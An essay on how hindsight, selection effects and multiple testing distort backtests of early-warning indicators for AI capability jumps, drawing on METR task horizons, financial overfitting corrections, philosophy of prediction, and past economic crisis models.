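Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) provides the classic evidence on hindsight bias. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence stating that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups were given a false outcome.

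| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without a reported outcome | Average estimate when told this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six such comparisons using four events. In all 24 cases, people told of an outcome considered it more likely than people told nothing did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

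Being told an outcome also changed how the students judged the evidence, which matters more for choosing indicators. They rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.8 among students told that the British had won, 4.1 among those told that the Gurkas had won and 4.3 among those not told the outcome. Someone who knows that AlphaGo won may likewise overrate how clearly the 2014 papers on move prediction pointed to that win.

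In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but this hardly helped, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Afterwards, if the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. Recollections of what experts expected from computer Go are therefore much weaker evidence than forecasts written down at the time.

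Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures may come from the same data, since both studies also examined depressive symptoms and report their main result in almost identical words. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but asking an analyst to disregard the outcome is a poor safeguard. Withholding the results from the people who design the measure is safer.

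### Short tasks for old models

METR's task horizon shows how far such blinding can go. Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that mostly took people more than a minute. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models but about every three months across the 2024 models alone, so the estimate was too unstable to extrapolate. They wanted a longer record, but older models failed almost all of these tasks.

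Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-2 solved 40% of them, a stand-in for GPT-3 solved 65% and a version of GPT-3.5 solved 95%. On the main suite of longer tasks, the GPT-3 stand-in scored zero and GPT-3.5 scored 1%. GPT-2 could not run in their test software, so they assumed it would also score zero on that suite. The early part of the trend thus depends almost entirely on tasks added to measure it.

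The researchers wrote the short tasks without running any models on them, so they could not have tuned the tasks to put GPT-2 or GPT-3 on the trend line. They started with 71 tasks and dropped five that more than one person had failed. But they knew the field's history. One group of tasks is simple arithmetic, and it was already well known that GPT-3 could do some of that.

In a discussion of the essay *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher argues that adding short tasks would have weakened the relationship between task length and success if models were no better at tasks that people finish quickly. Instead, the relationship became stronger. When another commenter removed the short tasks, success still fell by about the same amount each time task length doubled, but task length explained only 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%.

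Kwa and colleagues also took the trend from longer tasks and models since 2023, extended it backwards, and concluded that it agrees with the full record. The two doubling times are 172 and 207 days, a difference within the margin of error. Over six years, though, that difference adds up to about two doublings, or a factor of four in the horizon. The agreement supports steady exponential growth, but it is too loose to identify a jump in any particular year.

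These checks make the old models' scores reasonably trustworthy as history, but nobody could have used the horizon as an indicator before GPT-3 or o1. By 2025, its designers knew that language models had become useful for programming, and they chose software tasks, human working time and a logarithmic scale. Someone in 2019 might have measured translation or story-writing instead. If the horizon series appears to predict GPT-3, that is a retrodiction, meaning that the event is derived from a rule devised after it happened.

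The backtest is fairer from March 2025 onward, because METR had published the measure before the later models existed. An analyst still has to use the figures as they stood at the time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that leading models were crossing in 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. Many involved cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models, skills that developers were already trying to improve. A rise in the horizon might therefore partly reflect what developers had chosen to train, whether or not they were aiming at METR's test.

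### Studying only the systems that changed

Hindsight can distort a backtest even if every judgement in it follows a fixed rule. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrated this with simulated animal populations. Ecologists hope to predict sudden collapses by looking for fluctuations that grow larger and successive measurements that become more alike. Both can appear when worsening conditions push a population towards a tipping point.

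In these simulations, conditions never worsened. Each population fluctuated around a stable size, but if it fell below a critical level by chance, it tended to die out. Boettiger and Hastings examined the record just before each of 266 such collapses. They calculated both warning signs over a moving window and measured whether the signs tended to rise.

The same process produced every simulated population, but the similarity between neighbouring measurements and the amount of variation both rose more often in populations that collapsed than in a random sample of all the simulations. A population that collapses by chance usually does so through a rapid run of bad luck, which increases both measures and so resembles the warning that ecologists were looking for.

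Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as correct warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because a population in the same position at the time of the forecast would probably have recovered. The title of their paper refers to the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a matching person is innocent. The corresponding mistake with warning signs is to treat the hit rate as the share of alarms that prove right.

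The same thing can happen with an AI index. Suppose an index gains one point a month on average, with a standard deviation of one point, and each month's gain is independent of the others. In about one year in fifty, the index will gain at least 19 points instead of the usual 12. Someone watching the index live couldn't use a fast first half to predict the second, because the gains are independent. But an analyst who studies only the years with large gains will find that the index had already gained about ten points by the end of June, against the usual six, and could mistake this for a warning six months before the jump.

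*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that every known market crash in its data followed a strong rise in price variability. The researchers also examined less famous periods of rising markets and found seven similar increases that no crash had followed. A backtest that began with a list of crashes would have missed these seven false alarms.

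Boettiger and Hastings also tried a more specific test that fits a mathematical model of a system approaching a tipping point. It gave no false warnings on the 266 collapsed populations, though they caution that such methods are not immune to the problem. They prefer experiments with many replicates, where researchers see every system and not only the ones that changed. AI has only one history, so the nearest substitute is to run the indicator over the whole record, including years without a notable capability jump.

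### One hundred useless indicators

Analysts rarely test a single rule. Five data series, five thresholds and four time windows already make 100 indicators. Suppose they are all useless, and each happens to raise an alarm before 30% of jumps. The chance that a particular one catches all four is

0.3^4 = 0.0081

or less than 1%. If the 100 indicators are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches all four is

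1 − (1 − 0.0081)^100 ≈ 0.56

So an analyst who tries all 100 will probably find a perfect record even if none of them works.

Suppose one indicator works and catches 80% of jumps. It has a 41% chance of catching all four, since 0.8^4 = 0.41. If the analyst named it in advance, a perfect score is strong evidence that it works, because a working indicator is about 51 times as likely to get that score as a useless one (0.41 ÷ 0.0081).

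In a group of 100 indicators, at least one gets a perfect score 56% of the time if all are useless, and 74% of the time if one is real and the other 99 are useless. If all we know is that some indicator in the group got a perfect score, the evidence that the group contains a real one is therefore only about 1.3 to 1.

| Indicators tried | Chance of a perfect score if all are useless | Evidence that one is real |
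|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 51 to 1 |
| 10 | 8% | 5.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 33% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 56% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 300 | 91% | 1.04 to 1 |

The successful indicator's perfect record counts in its favor, however many others failed. If exactly one of the 100 is real and nothing else distinguishes them, the odds against any particular one start at 99 to 1. A perfect score improves those odds 51-fold, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the indicator is real. A good independent reason to prefer it, such as a known mechanism, would improve the starting odds, but only if that reason would have persuaded people before they saw the results.

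The 100 rules in a real search would not be independent, because a threshold of 1.9 and a threshold of 2 usually give the same alarms. If they behave like ten independent rules, the chance of a spurious perfect score falls to 8%. But the jumps may not be independent either. If the four jumps amount to only two separate cases, the chance that at least one of the ten rules gets a perfect score by luck rises to 61%. The calculation also ignores alarms in quiet periods, and a strict limit on those would eliminate some of the rules that scored perfectly by chance.

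### Corrections from finance

Investors have the same problem on a much larger scale, because a computer can test billions of trading rules on one set of prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, write that published backtests almost never state how many rules the researchers tried. They propose estimating the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the probability that the rule with the best results on the data used to choose it will rank below the median rule on other data.

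To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, an analyst cuts the record into blocks, uses half of them to choose the best rule, and then ranks that rule against the others on the remaining half. The analyst repeats this for every possible division into halves and counts how often the chosen rule ranks below the median on the half not used to choose it. The documentation for fynance's *pbo*, a software tool for this calculation, gives a default of 16 blocks, which allows 12,870 divisions.

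Four jumps allow only six divisions into two pairs, and a rule can score only zero, one or two on each pair, so the results would mostly be ties. If every candidate caught exactly two jumps, a rule that caught both in one pair must have missed both in the other. It would win on the first pair and always do worst on the second, whether or not the rules were any good. A rule that caught all four would come first or joint first in every division, even if it was just the luckiest of 100. Cutting the record into quarters doesn't solve this, since at least 12 of the 16 would contain no jump.

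A second correction applies to the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adjusts it for the number of strategies tried and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. The adjusted test compares the best strategy's ratio with the highest ratio expected from luck alone, instead of with zero. If the measured ratios of useless strategies follow a bell curve, the best of ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

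This idea is easier to apply to warning indicators than the ranking method is. Among 100 independent indicators that each catch 30% of jumps, the best should catch about 3.6 of the four jumps on average, so a perfect score is only slightly better than expected.

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) applies such corrections to well-known forecasts of when AI will reach human level. Saks builds trading systems and had seen six or seven of his own strategies fail after excellent backtests. He argues that AI forecasters usually fit a curve to one period and extend it without allowing for the other curves, periods and assumptions they could have chosen. His method, the Deflated Capability Forecast, widens a forecast's uncertainty interval to account for those alternatives.

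Saks applied the correction to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, which extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in methods to predict AI at the level of an AI researcher by about 2027. Before calculating anything, Saks registered a prediction that the correction would make the forecast's interval at least 2.3 times as wide. It made the interval only 1.285 times as wide, so a two-year interval would become about 2.6 years long instead of at least 4.6.

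Saks reports the failure prominently and concludes that his expectation was wrong but the method worked. The result alone can't show that the method worked. A small correction could mean that undisclosed searching had little effect on Aschenbrenner's forecast, or that the method misses most of the uncertainty. To tell which, someone would have to apply the method to many old forecasts and check how often the widened intervals contained the outcome.

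Saks acknowledges that several of the method's assumptions suit trading better than AI:

- The correction assumes that returns are independent and come from a distribution that stays the same. AI progress changes pace, and each model builds on earlier ones.
- It needs the number of alternatives tried, which forecasters rarely disclose and often could not count. Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might take over human work has about 70 adjustable parameters, which makes more than 2,400 pairs that someone could vary together.
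- Trading strategies have a standard measure of success. A forecast of AI capability has none, so the analyst must invent one, which is another choice that hindsight can affect.

The number of rules tried is easier to establish in a backtest of warning indicators than in a published forecast, because a program that carries out the whole search can record each one. That record will still omit any rules the analyst rejected beforehand after thinking about AlexNet.

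### Rules fixed before the event

One easy remedy is to leave out one jump. A program picks whichever of the 100 indicators did best on three jumps, then tests it on the fourth. About three useless indicators will have caught all three by luck, but a useless indicator picked this way still has only a 30% chance of catching the fourth. A hit on the fourth is therefore 2.7 times as likely from an indicator with an 80% hit rate as from a useless one. The program has to repeat the whole search each time it leaves out a different jump, because an indicator chosen for having caught all four will pass every round.

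The analyst who drew up the 100 candidates still knew about all four jumps. Bailey and colleagues make the same objection to holding back part of a financial record for testing, since experienced researchers remember how markets behaved in that period. They also cite a recommendation against holding back data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations.

Registering a rule in public before new jumps occur avoids this problem. The registration should list the alarm rule, the data version, the test for a jump, and every other rule the same people have registered. Otherwise they could register 100 rules and later mention only the one that worked. With the hit rates used above, each new jump the rule catches multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7, and each miss divides them by 3.5. Three hits in a row would give odds of 19 to 1, but would take about ten years at the pace of the four famous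 jumps.

Past lists of warning signs offer a quicker test, because some of the events they anticipate have had time to happen. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* appeared in early 2025, after the first reasoning models. It describes a slow and a fast path to AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and names signs that the public should see on the fast path. They include another major step in reasoning models during 2025, agents that can work for several hours, success on tasks without clear right answers, continued rapid growth in spending on data centres, and at least one fundamental breakthrough a year. Many of these signs should show major progress there in 2025, and nearly all should in 2026.

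Some signs on the list have held up well, since the longest measured task horizons passed eight hours in 2026. The evidence on tasks without clear answers is weaker, as METR still found models poor at work requiring judgement. Other signs are hard to score. One is that OpenAI's o3 model "consistently wows people". Another is a fundamental breakthrough, and two judges could easily disagree about which new technique counts as one. Knowing the outcome can therefore bias the scoring, even though the author published the list in advance.

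According to the same list, the most important sign is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which may be invisible outside the leading laboratories. In the list's slow scenario, AI speeds up researchers' work by "only a factor of two". Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of capability progress counts as dramatic acceleration. These are different quantities, since researchers could work twice as fast without models improving twice as fast. But a judge given only the phrase "twice as fast" could count the same news as evidence for either path, so a published list needs to define the quantity as well as the threshold.

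## What success on past jumps shows about unprecedented events

Suppose the designers of an indicator registered it in advance, and it then caught every jump for ten years. That would be a good record. But the event many people most want to be warned about, AI systems taking over AI research, would still be unlike anything in it. To apply the record to that event, an analyst has to make four claims:

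1. The indicator raised alarms before past jumps.
2. It did so because it tracks what caused them.
3. The same cause will produce the new event.
4. The indicator will stay linked to that cause at levels of capability beyond any seen so far.

A backtest can establish only the first claim. If each of the other three has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, there is a 34% chance that all three are. The indicator could still give warning if one of them were false, but its past successes would no longer be a reason to expect it to.

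### Causes and the limits of the record

An alarm can precede a jump without any connection to its cause, as the compute alarm for the language model SNM-skip did before AlphaGo.

Even when a signal reflects something real, people may disagree about the cause. In November 2026, METR analysed data on the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, their initial training on text. Progress appeared to speed up around March. AI's help with research is one possible explanation, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary one, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation. The cause matters for forecasting because a company that is catching up will eventually use up its backlog, whereas AI-driven research could keep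 accelerating.

People made the discoveries behind the four famous jumps, so those jumps are weak evidence about what happens when AI does the research. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that each improvement in AI would make the next one come faster. AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common but very rarely fast and persistent enough to dominate events. It would change its mind if given a specific reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is some evidence that a loop has started but doesn't show how long it will last.

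AI Impacts also notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last. This could make the loop easier to detect early than a sudden jump like o1.

The indicator's link to capability may also change outside the range where it has been measured. Fithian later found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. That would have been hard to predict from models like GPT-4, which had a task horizon of about four minutes and was only just reaching that range. For tasks that take people several weeks, difficulty could again barely rise with length, or it could rise steeply.

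In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original task-horizon paper's main authors raises a more basic problem. METR's longer tasks are all self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. He or she also points out that long extrapolations are sensitive to their assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one poorly known number, which sets how quickly successive doublings of the horizon get harder or easier, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

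### Fitting known facts and predicting new ones

Philosophers have long argued over whether a theory gains less support from facts it was built to fit than from facts it predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) presents Ronald Giere's argument for the extreme view that facts used to build a theory give it no support, because they could not have refuted it. Suppose an analyst lowers an indicator's compute threshold from 2 to 1.9 so that it catches GPT-3. The indicator can no longer miss GPT-3, so on Giere's view catching it is no evidence that the indicator works.

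Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If 30% of a large number of random draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black is chosen to fit the draws, but the draws still support it well. This depends on already knowing that the draws come at random from one urn. Similarly, if analysts already knew that compute outliers precede jumps, they could use GPT-3 to decide where to put the threshold. They don't know that, and the backtest has to find out whether it is true.

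John Worrall similarly argues that a fact used to set an adjustable part of a theory can support the resulting version over other versions, but not the general theory they all share. By this standard, an analyst who used AlphaGo to choose the alarm window and GPT-3 to choose the threshold would have only AlexNet and o1 left as evidence for the indicator.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, are more lenient. They suggest that building a theory from known facts is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means matching known data so closely that the theory captures accidents as well as real patterns. AlexNet could therefore give some support to a simple rule whose threshold is based on the relative costs of errors, even though the rule's designers knew about AlexNet. It would give much less support to a rule with a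 different threshold for every field and decade. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that fitting known facts can even have an advantage of its own.

Patrick Maher's coin example shows why a successful prediction is still impressive. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and forecasts heads for the next one. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last forecast more, because so many correct guesses suggest a reliable method. A rule registered before several jumps can earn similar trust by predicting them correctly.

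Deborah Mayo focuses on the severity of a test, meaning how likely a claim would have been to fail the test if it were false. A useless rule registered in advance would rarely detect four jumps in a row, so four hits would severely test the claim that the rule detects jumps of that kind. They would not if the rule had been chosen by searching through 100 rules. Even if a rule is registered in advance, past jumps can't severely test the claim that it will warn of automated AI research, because a rule that will miss that event could have exactly the same score on past jumps as one that will detect it.

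### What happened to crisis models

Economists have been able to see how their warning models fared in later crises. Besides the model of Kaminsky and colleagues, Berg and Pattillo tested two others on the Asian crisis of 1997, all three designed before it. They ranked countries by how badly the crisis hit them and compared this with each model's forecasts:

| Model | Crises it was designed to explain | Variation in the 1997 rankings it explained |
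|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky and colleagues | Crises in 20 countries since 1970 | 28% |
| Frankel and Rose | Crashes in more than 100 developing countries from 1971 to 1992 | 11% |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco | The wave of crises in 1995 that followed Mexico's | 5% at best |

Only the first result was statistically significant, and even that model's forecasts could be misleading. During 1996 it consistently gave Brazil and the Philippines a crisis probability above 30%, but by its definition neither had a crisis in 1997. It gave Thailand and Indonesia less than 17%, but both had a crisis that year.

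The third model looks overfitted. It used seven coefficients to explain differences among 20 countries, and it accounted for 69% of the variation in the 1995 crises but almost none in the 1997 crises. Tornell then made apparently small changes and got good results for 1997, but Berg and Pattillo report that other researchers found the new version performed poorly on the crises of 1998. They conclude that carefully fitting a small set of crises is not a promising way to predict the next round. An AI indicator fitted to four jumps would have the same weakness.

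The 2008 crisis was even harder to predict. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) compared 107 countries using more than 60 possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier. Although they already knew which countries had suffered most, they found that only the earlier rise in share prices reliably predicted severity, while house prices and the quality of regulation did not.

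The crisis may have had different causes in different countries, or it may have come from a global shock that hit every country or a national shock that spread from somewhere like the United States. In the last two cases, a country's own finances would have been of little use in predicting how badly it would suffer. Any of these explanations would be a problem for warning models, which also have to predict when a crisis will happen.

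Other studies were more encouraging. Rose and Spiegel (2011), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, still found few reliable indicators, but countries with current account surpluses (broadly, those that earned more abroad than they spent there) seemed better protected from the slowdown. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos (2010) took their candidate indicators from more than 80 earlier papers instead of looking for variables that fit 2008. They found that a country's foreign reserves in 2007 consistently helped predict how badly the crisis would affect it. This is better evidence than a new search would provide, because reserves had already stood out in studies of earlier crises.

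So some relationships carry over to a new crisis. But reserves helped predict which countries would suffer, not when the crisis would come. For a single worldwide change in AI, people mainly need to know when it will happen.

### How the link could break

AI-driven research could weaken the link between training compute and capability, because better methods would improve models without larger training runs. It would also shorten lead times. If everything moved twice as fast, an alarm that would have come six months before a jump would come only three months before. The public may have learned about 16 weeks late that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold, and a delay that long would use up those three months.

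Laboratories can also train models on whatever an indicator measures. According to the METR note, any task a computer can grade can become a training exercise. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the laboratories' own training exercises, which is hard. If benchmark scores rise faster than the models' usefulness, indicators based on them will produce more false alarms.

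A published warning can change the outcome too. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments or lenders might react to a signal and avoid the crisis, so a correct alarm would look false in the record. If a developer's safeguards depend on an indicator that can be measured in several defensible ways, the developer also has an incentive to choose one that keeps the indicator below the threshold.

Developers may become more secretive just when their data become most useful. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it grows as AI gets better at research.

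OpenAI has been more open about its own progress. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, states that the company's agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but cautions that bottlenecks will probably make overall progress slower than measures such as the amount of code written suggest. In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on where its agents remain unreliable.

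### Naam's comparison with company data

That second report gave Naam much of the data for his argument that benchmarks have drifted from real work. For matching models, the 80% task horizons he inferred from capability-index scores were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. For the leading models on 1 September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

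Some of the gap may come from tasks that no model could complete, for instance because a file is missing. If 15% of real tasks are like this, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. Under METR's formula with β = 1, this alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam answers this objection, along with doubts about using the capability index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he studied.

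The gap is probably smaller at a 50% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If this figure and the 12-minute horizon describe the same model, its 50% horizon is roughly two hours, about ten times its 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only four to six times the 80% horizon. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to around 15-fold.

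That is still a large gap, but METR has never treated its horizons as valid for every kind of work. Its note cites a follow-up study in which horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. The note defends the long-run growth rate as the main result, not the horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time barely changed when the horizons shifted substantially.

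Naam disputes the growth rate itself, claiming that the gap is widening. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't rule this out, because it used METR's own tasks, and progress on other work could be slower. But Naam's evidence of slower growth at OpenAI covers only June to October. At the recent pace, METR's horizon would double about once in that time, and a twofold difference is no larger than the usual uncertainty in a single estimate. A year of data from several companies would be a much better test.

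METR's growth rate also has weaknesses. People have not completed most of the longer tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimates how long those tasks take. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the acceleration in 2025 could be partly an error. ErnestScribbler also could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, that could change the doubling time.

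An average horizon can also obscure which parts of research are hardest to automate. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. If people still have to do the hardest parts, the average could rise quickly without bringing fully automated research much closer.

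### A range for the hit rate

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new event will resemble past jumps, and the indicator catches 80% of jumps of that kind. Let x be its unknown hit rate on events of any other kind. Then

overall hit rate = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × x

Because x must be between 0 and 1, the overall hit rate is between 40% and 90%. The range depends heavily on how likely the new event is to resemble the old ones:

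| Chance that the event resembles past jumps | Lowest hit rate | Highest hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 82% |
| 70% | 56% | 86% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 20% | 16% | 96% |

More tests on past jumps would give a better estimate of the 80%, but they would not narrow these ranges. The 80% is uncertain because even after four hits in four tests, the true rate could be as low as 40%. That would lower the bottom of the 50% row to 20%.

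The lowest value is probably too pessimistic, because an indicator unrelated to the new event would still sometimes go off by chance. If it goes off in 10% of quiet periods, x is about 10% and the overall hit rate is 45%.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Suppose an indicator that will catch the new event has a 90% chance of doing well on past jumps. One that will miss the event has a 50% chance, because it may track a cause that used to matter and no longer does. If an indicator is equally likely to catch or miss the event before testing, a good backtest raises the chance that it will catch the event from 50% to 64%. A bad backtest lowers it to 17%.

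Karl Popper took a similar view of scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists should reject a theory that fails a test and only tentatively accept one that passes. Tentatively accepting an indicator means continuing to watch and test it.

The asymmetry holds only if a good indicator would also have worked in the past, which is not always true. AI did almost none of the research behind the four famous jumps, so an indicator that tracked AI's share of research would have missed all of them. That indicator might still be the best available sign that AI is taking over research. An indicator's designers should state in advance which cause it tracks and which past jumps it should have caught, so that this exception can't be used to excuse any indicator that fails.

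### Using an indicator that might fail

People who reject a poorly tested indicator still have to base their decisions on something, and the alternatives may be worse. Before the Asian crisis, the rating agency Moody's gave no sign of concern about the affected countries until February 1997, when it put Thailand on a negative outlook. Berg and Pattillo also cite research showing that currency traders' expectations did not help predict crises. The model of Kaminsky and colleagues was unreliable but somewhat informative. Defenders of METR's horizons make a similar argument. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

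How useful a weak indicator is depends on whether people act on its alarms or on its silence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of the event in the coming period, and the indicator's false-alarm rate is 10%:

| | Hit rate of 80% | Hit rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event after an alarm | 47% | 33% |
| Chance of the event after no alarm | 2% | 6% |

With a hit rate of 45%, an alarm still more than triples the estimated chance of the event, which could easily justify extra testing or stronger safeguards. The increase would be smaller if training on benchmarks had raised the false-alarm rate. But the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated chance only from 10% to about 6%. A developer that relaxed its safeguards whenever there was no alarm could end up less safe than one that had no indicator.
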